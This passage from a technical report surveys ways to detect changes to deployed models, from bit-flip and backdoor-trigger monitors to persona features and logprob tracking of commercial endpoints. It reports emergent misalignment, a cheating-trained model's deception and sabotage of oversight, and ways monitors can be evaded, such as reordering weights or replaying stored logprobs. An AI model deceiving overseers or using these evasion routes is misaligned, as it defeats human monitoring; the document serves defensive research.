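The detector transferred well to damage somewhat different from its training examples. After training on bit flips chosen to do the most harm, it was 95.5% accurate on flips of that kind and 93.8% accurate on random ones. Its accuracy averaged 94.8% across several pairs of different networks or image collections. All of these tests involved bit flips, so they don't show whether it would detect fine-tuning or a substituted model. Rahaman and colleagues report at least 93.8% accuracy against attackers who know which statistics the monitor uses, but they base this claim on their own tests.

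After an alarm, the system finds the layers whose statistics have moved furthest from the clean reference, relative to their original size, and resets any extreme weight in those layers to the layer's average. In one test, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 5.2% to 72.5%, compared with 75.3% originally. For Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, accuracy rose only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% originally.

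### Why the two monitors seem to disagree

A single random bit flip usually does no harm. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor treated such flips as normal, but Rahaman and colleagues' detector was 91.3% accurate in their test of them.

The labelled examples could be one reason. A monitor trained only on a clean model needs ranges wide enough to cover everything that model normally does. A classifier trained on both clean and damaged models can draw its boundary where the two differ, even if every value is within its normal range. However, someone must first damage models to create the training examples, and the classifier may not detect kinds of damage that were not among them.

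Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues, in *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations*, also avoid labelled damage. Their method fits a boundary around the activations of one hidden layer while the network works normally. In the basic version, the boundary is a sphere that encloses most of the normal activation patterns, if necessary after a transformation of the data. With centre c and radius R, a new pattern z falls outside it if

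$$\lVert z-c\rVert > R.$$

The method was tested on direct changes to the weights as well as on changed inputs, and it often missed few changes while keeping false alarms at the intended rate. No method was best in every setting. Senaratne points out in a conference abstract that patterns outside the boundary can mean either changed data or changed weights. Patterns can also stay inside the boundary after a harmful change. For example, the two-unit network that exchanged its answers produces the same two patterns as before, so it would never cross the boundary.

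The methods also differ in what they measure. Sateesan and Dushku check eight numbers from a single inference, whereas Rahaman and colleagues use statistics from every layer over a batch of inputs, including comparisons with a stored profile. Averaging over a batch reduces noise, and measuring every layer means a fault may show up close to where it occurs.

The false-alarm rates also differ, but this can't explain much of the gap. If the detector's scores are normally distributed, catching about 87% of changed models with 4.2% false alarms means that changed models score, on average, almost three standard deviations higher than clean ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, close to Sateesan and Dushku's rate for a single inference, the detector would still catch about 70%.

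The inputs to the classifier probably matter more. Its most informative measurements included mean squared error and loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. An operator can't compute loss on live traffic, because it arrives without correct answers. An operator with labelled test images can compute it, but could use those images as reference inputs instead.

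Rahaman and colleagues also ran the clean and attacked models on the same dataset, so differences in the mix of inputs could not hide the damage. Such differences could hide it on live traffic, and small shifts would then take many samples to detect. They leave to future work how the detector responds to harmless changes in the inputs. A fair comparison would run both monitors on the same corrupted models and unlabelled traffic, with the same false-positive rate. Without one, the 91.3% is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag a flipped bit in a deployed model.

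### False alarms when changes are rare

In practice, almost every check will be of an unchanged model, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 100 of a million checks are of a changed model. If a monitor catches 87% of the changes, as estimated above for Rahaman and colleagues' detector, and raises false alarms on 4.2% of the unchanged models, it will produce 87 true alarms and about 42,000 false ones, or about one true alarm in every 480.

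In general, let π be the share of checks that concern a changed model, h the share of those that raise an alarm, and f the false-positive rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{changed}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The 96% precision that Geissler and colleagues reported also depends on the ratio of faulty to fault-free cases, which was about two to one in their data. At that ratio, 96% precision and 98% recall imply a false-positive rate of about 8%. If only 100 cases in a million were faulty, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.1%.

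The table shows the same calculation for each monitor. For Sateesan and Dushku, the calculation assumes that all 100 changes are as harmful as the least conspicuous of their harmful models.

| Monitor | Changes caught | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues | 98% | about 8% | 98 | about 82,000 |
| Rahaman and colleagues, one random flip | about 87% | 4.2% | 87 | about 42,000 |
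| Sateesan and Dushku, one inference | 66.5% | 1.03% | 67 | about 10,300 |
| Sateesan and Dushku, two of three | 74% | 0.03% | 74 | about 320 |

The last row has by far the fewest false alarms. But if the changes were harmless, the monitor would flag changed and unchanged models equally often, so it would miss nearly all of the 100 changed models.

A monitor that catches 87% of changes would need a false-positive rate of about one in 11,500 for half of its alarms to be real. Repeated measurement could bring the share of real alarms close to half. If Rahaman and colleagues' detector had to flag a model on three independent measurements in a row before raising an alarm, it would catch about 66 of the 100 changed models and give about 74 false alarms. The gain would be smaller in practice because measurements of the same live traffic are rarely independent.

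After an alarm, a different kind of check is therefore more useful than measuring the same traffic again. An operator could rerun reference inputs or compare a checksum. With a false-positive rate of 4.2%, this would require about 42,000 follow-up checks per million instead of a million, but it would not catch changes that the activation monitor had missed.

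## Averages along chosen features in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so it rarely produces the enormous activations that reveal a flipped exponent bit, and a layer's overall mean may hardly change even when the model starts to behave differently. Researchers studying fine-tuned language models therefore often measure activations along a single direction that represents a recognisable feature, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

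### Directions, projections and sparse features

The activations of a layer with d units form a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a list v of d numbers with length 1. The projection of an activation pattern a onto v is

$$v\cdot a = \sum_k v_k a_k,$$

which measures how far a extends in that direction.

Suppose a layer has two units, and an engineer runs two reference inputs before and after fine-tuning. The chosen direction is v = (−0.6, 0.8).

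| Version | Input 1 | Input 2 | Mean length | Layer mean | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (4, 3) | (8, 6) | 7.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| After | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 7.5 | 5.25 | 2.1 |

Both layer-wide averages stay the same while the projection changes. Tracking the mean of each unit would also reveal the change, because the mean projection is v·μ, where μ is the vector of unit means.

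Monitoring the average along a well-chosen direction can detect a shift with fewer inputs than testing the whole layer. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the mean activation of a 1,000-unit layer by a distance D along a direction v, and the activations vary independently with standard deviation σ in every direction. By the earlier formula, monitoring v takes about 14.9σ²/D² inputs. Testing the total length of the shift takes about 12 times as many, because that test adds up noise from all 1,000 directions. A randomly chosen direction typically captures only 1/√1000 of the shift, so monitoring it takes about 1,000 times as many inputs as monitoring v. A shift at right angles to the monitored direction does not change the average along it.

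One way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations on one kind of text from those on a contrasting kind. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that Chen and colleagues (2025) studied directions for character traits, called persona vectors, and how to use them to control those traits during fine-tuning.

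A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a chosen contrast. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i v_i.$$

Each entry is a feature, and fᵢ is its activation. On any one token, nearly all features have zero activation. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts on which fᵢ is largest.

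A feature's activation can change much more than the projection onto its direction. Suppose the dictionary contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder can use only one entry at a time. It then represents (4, 3) as 5 times the first entry and (3, 4) as 5 times the second. If the vector for input 1 changes from (4, 3) to (3, 4), the second feature's activation rises from 0 to 5, while the projection onto its direction rises only from 4.8 to 5.

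### Persona features and bad advice

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the features that change when it happens.

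They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They also used coding requests with secure and insecure answers. Models fine-tuned on bad answers became misaligned, as measured on 44 test prompts. One model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Models fine-tuned on good answers in the same fields did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment.

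The sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features and used 64 per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on middle-layer activations of the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the models before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards. The averages covered all tokens in the test conversations except the system message, which contains standing instructions.

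Testing each feature at a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 21,000 false alarms on an unchanged model. Wang and colleagues instead ranked the features by how much their averages had risen, kept the top 1,000, and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect, which ranked tenth, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

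The change in this one average separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fields tested, even when the researchers measured it on a single prompt. They had used nine of the misaligned models to produce the ranking, which makes the separation weaker evidence. However, Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

The average also rose when the training data contained too few bad answers for the behavioural test to show a problem. In training sets of 6,000 examples, 5% bad answers substantially raised the average for the toxic persona feature, with both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers with health advice and 75% with code.

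These were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result does not show that the 5% model would have misbehaved later. Its raised average correctly indicates bad training data but may be a false alarm about behaviour. A model trained to cheat on coding problems is better evidence that the feature can give early warning. It also scored zero on the 44 prompts while the feature was more active than before, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

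After fine-tuning on human-written code, maths solutions and general answers, some models gave misaligned and rambling replies although the toxic persona feature was not very active. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned replies 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8%. Wang and colleagues think this is probably not the same effect as emergent misalignment, because the misalignment fell below 1% when they considered only sufficiently coherent models. An engineer who monitored only this feature could still have overlooked the change.

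On live traffic, a change in the inputs could also move the average, because the feature responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character.

Wang and colleagues also knew which behaviour they were looking for. To see how much this helped, they re-ranked the features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor could read 100 features, but an outside auditor might not have the fine-tuning data needed for this ranking.

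A feature can also rise because of the subject of the training data. Fine-tuning on car advice may well activate a feature for engines whether the advice is good or bad. A follow-up study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a comparison designed to cancel out such shifts. It takes the 200 features that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each field, prioritises those that recur across fields, and then selects among them by hand according to what they appear to represent, which requires some idea of what misbehaviour looks like.

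### Traces on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shows up even on text that has nothing to do with it. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with between one and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad advice, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and computed the average difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

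$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right].$$

If fine-tuning adds the same vector b to the activations on every text, this average is close to b. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the contribution of differences that vary independently from text to text about a hundredfold.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the average using Patchscope, which converts it into a list of related tokens. They also used the average to steer the model. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", and the steered model responded to a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth shares.

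An agent built on GPT-5 was given these results and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad aim for 82% of the models without prompting them, and for 91% after sending up to five prompts to each model and its original. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The experiment tested how well an agent could describe a change that had been made, so it gives no false-positive rate for unchanged models. Detecting a change should be easier than describing it, because an unchanged model would differ from the original only by numerical noise. The result is still encouraging for detection with reference inputs, because the change had an effect on almost any text.

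Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes reduces the training error. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

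Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. As few as 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web samples, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying the core topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, but in two of the three models this effect was much smaller than the loss of the trace.

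In models trained on bad advice, adding ordinary chat data to the training set also weakened the trace, but the models remained misaligned. The amount of misalignment depended far more on which bad advice was used than on the added chat data. These results are more worrying for monitoring because they show that an average activation difference can shrink much more than the behaviour an operator hopes to detect with it.

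### Directions taken from the weights

Someone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can find directions without choosing prompts or training an autoencoder. In a method called WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the tuned ones in each matrix that writes to the residual stream. They then apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks the difference into simple parts:

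$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here vᵢ is a direction in the matrix's input, uᵢ is a direction in its output, and σᵢ is the strength of the link between them, numbered from strongest to weakest. For an input activation a, fine-tuning adds σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ to the output for each i.

Suppose fine-tuning adds the matrix [[0, 0.3], [0, 0.4]]. This matrix has a single part, with v = (0, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 0.5. The input (2, 0) produces the same output as before. If a secret trigger phrase changes the input to (2, 10), the matrix adds (3, 4) to the output, and this change lies along u.

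Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model handles ordinary conversations, they compute the cosine similarity between every token's activations h and each direction u,

$$\cos(h,u) = \frac{h\cdot u}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

and record the lowest and highest values. The monitor flags a later conversation if any token falls outside this range by more than 0.01. It then widens the range to include the new value, so a second use of the same trigger might not raise an alarm.

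After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new low in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new high, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The method leaves out the last three layers, which gives a 32-layer model 1,160 directions. Each has separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, so t is 2,320, and 45,000 conversations give a bound of about 10%. The measured rate was below 1% for the models with backdoors, probably because one odd conversation often sets new highs or lows in many directions and because of the 0.01 margin.

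The table gives results for backdoors, which made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and for "unlearning", which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or suppress a kind of content. The percentages of uses caught are for whole conversations, including the model's answer.

| Change made by fine-tuning | Uses caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added with LoRA, five models | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
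| Backdoor added by tuning all weights, averages for three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor added through reward-based training, average of five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The 67% comes from a backdoor with three possible triggers, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to this overlap. When they repeated the experiment with rarer triggers, the share caught before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the total rose only to 70%, so the overlap can explain only part of the weakness. The quality of the training data may also matter. An earlier version of the paper gave averages of 56–99% for the models with all weights tuned, which had learned from an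 inconsistent dataset and often produced incoherent text.

In the same paper, Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch, which monitors separate directions, with a test that uses a whole layer. The whole-layer test measures the length of the difference between the tuned and original models' middle-layer activations and flags unusually large values. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of trigger uses in the five models with reward-based backdoors. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in each model at a lower false-positive rate. Separate directions can also distinguish the backdoor from the safety training that the same models received, which the length cannot do. The whole-layer test flagged 39–85% of harmful prompts without a trigger.

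A meaningful direction helps detect a weight change only if its meaning is relevant to that change. Zhong and Raghunathan built a direction by contrasting a request for cheerful words with a request for curses. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, whereas one of the directions from the weight difference could.

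The method also needs the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, they detected every trigger use in two of the five models but only 7–45% in the other three, at a false-positive rate of about 10%.

An operator who has both sets of weights can subtract them to learn that they differ. WeightWatch also shows which conversations the difference affects. It raises no alarm for a backdoor that nobody triggers. If someone triggers a backdoor while the monitor is recording its normal ranges, those ranges will include the backdoor's effects.

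An attacker could also defeat the method with a change that preserves the model's function, such as reordering its hidden dimensions, because the subtraction would then compare weights that do not correspond. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this weakness and suggest checking the overall size of the weight difference, which reordering would make suspiciously large.

### From laboratory fine-tuning to product updates

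An ordinary product update usually trains a model on many subjects at once, which is closer to the mixtures that weakened the trace than to 40,000 documents about one false belief. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing the base and chat versions of three models. The average activation difference was no more informative about chat training than their baselines, except for a few Chinese tokens of unclear relevance in one model. They used a public chat dataset because they did not have the real training data, so they could have missed traces of something specific to these models, but the contrast with the 33 narrow models is large.

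Minder and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had each adapted to one professional field, to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. This fine-tuning left almost no trace in the activations. Still, an agent that saw only the activation results did better than one that could send the models 50 prompts. When the first agent could also question the models, it often got sidetracked and lost most of this advantage.

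The order of training also seems to matter. In another test, Minder and colleagues compared base models with chat models that had later learned false facts, so the difference included both stages of training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A narrow batch of data may therefore leave a readable trace if it comes at the end of a broad update, but not if it is spread throughout.

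Directions from the weights might work better for broad updates. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ran a million conversations through each tuned model, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones with the most extreme values in each direction. Several of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, and on 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Extreme values can reveal a habit that appears in few conversations, whereas an average over the opening tokens of web text would probably miss it.

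Political content made up 2–4% of OLMo's tuning data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour, which is possible but hard to verify from the directions alone. They also had no complete list of what the updates changed, so this test cannot measure the share of those changes that the method found.

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after brief fine-tuning, when most internal features should still mean the same thing. They warn that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary of features for both models. They also expect unwanted features to stand out less when a broad update changes many others.

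An operator who updates a model on purpose also needs a baseline other than reruns of the unchanged model, because every update will change the averages by more than the noise between reruns. The false-positive rate that matters is the share of acceptable updates that raise an alarm. If past acceptable updates are representative of the next one, an alarm that goes off only when the toxic persona feature rises more than it did in any of the last 99 has a 1% false-positive rate. Cursor, which has released updates as often as every five hours, could collect 99 in about three weeks at that rate. A company that releases four models a year would need almost 25 years.

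## Comparing a model's outputs over time

Customers of a commercial language model usually can't see its weights or activations, so they can't compute feature averages or weight differences. But they can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. Some tests compare benchmark scores, which reflect only whether each answer is right. Others compare the words of the answers, or the probabilities from which the model sampled those words.

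### Benchmark scores

Two models can get the same score but fail in different ways. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that each solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming tasks. One wrote code that didn't work, while the other, which was compressed to four bits, wrote nonsense, including a long row of exclamation marks.

Benchmark audits also typically use the model's most probable token at every step, so a shift in the probabilities doesn't affect the score unless it changes which token is most probable.

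An overall score can hide a failure in one kind of task. In exploratory tests on several versions of language models, Chishti and Oyinloye (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026) found that tests aimed at particular risks could uncover declines that overall metrics missed.

Frequent benchmarking is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

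### The distribution of generated text

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) ask a model for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measure simple features of each text, such as its length or how positive it sounds, but not whether it is correct. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of each feature in two samples.

This method easily distinguished five older OpenAI models. Dima and colleagues then mixed texts from two of the models to simulate an update that happens while the monitor is still collecting its sample. Word count worked best. With 11,000 texts per sample, it distinguished 97% of the pairs of samples whose share of new-model texts differed by three percentage points, but none of those that differed by two.

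These limits are probably too optimistic. In one comparison using another feature, perplexity, with 22,000 texts per sample, replacing 1% of the texts produced a maximum gap of only 0.003 between the cumulative distributions. Two independent samples of that size from an unchanged model would typically show a gap of about 0.008, so the paired samples probably shared most of their texts. This overlap removes noise that a real monitor would face.

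In a separate experiment, Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3 70B's instructions telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A line about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the average, to 0.48. The weights were the same throughout, and individual reviews looked ordinary, but the test detected both changes.

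Gao and colleagues compare the texts token by token. Their method, Model Equality Testing, draws several completions of each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under test, or from the same service at two different times. For two completions y and y′ of the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy,

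$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)],$$

where P and Q mark the two sources. If the sources have the same distribution, completions match as often across the two groups as within them, and the distance is zero.

In the toy network, a weight change lowered the probability of output A from 0.56 to 0.32. Two outputs drawn before the change agree with probability 0.508, two drawn after it agree with probability 0.564, and one drawn before and one drawn after agree with probability 0.478. The distance is 0.508 + 0.564 − 2 × 0.478 = 0.116.

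For longer completions, the distance adds up the squared differences in each token's probability at each position. It therefore misses a change that affects only which tokens appear together. If a model used to answer "red car" or "blue van" equally often and now answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero even when the distributions differ, but they found that it needed fewer samples than measures without this flaw.

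The test used 25 prompts, with ten completions of each. At a 5% false-positive rate, its median power was 77.4% across changes that included compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. Power was much lower for 16-bit copies of 32-bit models. After 42 steps of fine-tuning on programming data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia.

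In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints on which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. The outputs of eleven matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version of the published weights. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's text was also less varied than the original's. A lower temperature than the 1 that Gao and colleagues requested could have caused this, so the difference does not prove that Perplexity had altered the weights.

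Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models and found that one service's "GPT-5" differed from the official version on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass would not have proved that a service provided the model it claimed to, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

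### One prompt and one output token

Logprob tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, needs far less text. The customer sends the single letter "x" and requests one output token, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates. The customer does this N times before a possible change and N times after it.

If a token is among the listed candidates in one response but missing from another, the method assigns it the lowest logprob listed in the response that omits it, since the missing value cannot be higher.

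Next, it averages each token's logprob within each group of N responses. If āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the two averages for token i, and n tokens appear in the responses overall, the test statistic is their mean absolute difference,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

A permutation test on the 2N pooled responses then decides whether S is larger than noise would produce.

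In the toy network, the logprob of A falls from −0.58 to −1.14, and that of B rises from −0.83 to −0.39. The absolute differences are 0.56 and 0.44, so S is 0.50.

Logprobs carry much more information than a sampled token. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 sampled answers, but every response includes its logprob if the token is among the listed candidates.

### Results on TinyChange

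To compare how well methods detect small changes, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, with or without LoRA, by removing some of its weights, or by adding random noise to all of them. They applied it to five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants. To make detection hard, they fine-tuned the models on GPT-4's answers in real conversations, which resemble what the models already write.

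Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original model with ten from a variant. For logprob tracking, the test prompts shared batches with random chat requests, which reproduced the numerical noise of a busy server. The benchmark method used 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
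|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 MMLU questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The first two methods differ more clearly in cost than in AUC, where their intervals overlap. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one new sample per prompt every hour. At that rate, collecting ten new responses to each prompt after a change takes ten hours.

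The AUC of 0.670 for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its 77.4% power in the earlier experiments, because TinyChange contains many much smaller changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one in a thousand of a variant's weights had been removed, the MMLU questions when one in 16 had been removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half had been removed.

Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step did. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA restricting weight changes to a few directions. The learning rate may also matter, because they used the same very low rate for both kinds of training, whereas people usually train with LoRA at a much higher rate than they use to train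 all the weights. A typical commercial LoRA update may therefore be easier to detect than the LoRA variants tested.

The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the letter "x" did.

### Why this average works

Logprob tracking compares average logprobs for a prompt that never changes. Comparing averages can miss a weight change in many ways, but the fixed prompt prevents most of them. A change in the mix of users can't mask a weight change or be mistaken for one, and averaging only has to remove numerical noise.

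It also compares each token separately. In the toy network, the average of the two logprobs moves only from −0.70 to −0.76, because the fall for A and the rise for B nearly cancel. Averaging the absolute differences instead gives 0.50. The MMLU test benefited from the same approach, since Chauvin and colleagues compared the accuracy on each question instead of total scores.

The logarithm also helps by giving unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. A fall in probability from 1% to 0.5% changes S as much as a fall from 50% to 25%.

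The fixed prompt is also the method's main limitation. Fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout the network, so they usually affect the response to "x". But the method would miss a change that affects only other prompts or only later tokens, for example if a provider shortened answers by making the model more likely to stop.

### Suspected changes at commercial providers

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

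The field study compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. Because the dates of real changes were unknown, it used a strict threshold and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the toy network reversed an answer, but its S was 0.50, so it would not have counted. The field study therefore could not have found most of the small changes that the method detects in the laboratory, and the true number of changes may be much higher than the number it found.

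No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to Chauvin and colleagues. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the suspected changes was probably not a weight change. On a model served by Chutes, the text of the candidate tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text.

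These doubts matter to anyone who relies on published test results. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers disclose, warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompt and reply with stored logprobs. A provider can also make the method more expensive without intending to hide anything, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. If a provider returns no logprobs, customers can use border inputs, which are prompts for which the most likely output tokens are nearly tied.

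### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The cause was three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models, not altered weights. The company described the faults in a postmortem published that September.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

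The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

The third was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and failures could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

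Anthropic began fixing the faults on 2 September and had deployed its routing fix across its own service by 16 September. It had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups. Anthropic said these checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not indicate a single cause.

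When only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a benchmark would have needed about 58,000 questions to detect the problem at the 1% level with 90% power. This estimate uses the earlier sample-size formula and assumes that the model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but gets every misrouted question wrong, which would lower its score by 0.64 points. At the 16% peak, about 150 questions would have been enough, provided that the evaluation ran on the affected servers. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

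Logprob tracking might not have done much better in the early weeks. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and averaging over 24 responses would have diluted the effect of the misrouted one. Logprob tracking could also have missed the third fault if the server computed the logprobs before the faulty selection step. Checking the text for unexpected characters is a cruder method but well suited to detecting the second fault, and Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process.

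### Similar incidents in 2026

The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were even harder to detect from outside. According to Anthropic, they affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. A customer who sent fixed prompts to the API would therefore have found no change. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-token test could not have triggered it even inside Claude Code.

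In several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic also found no decline from the instruction to be brief. After users complained, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

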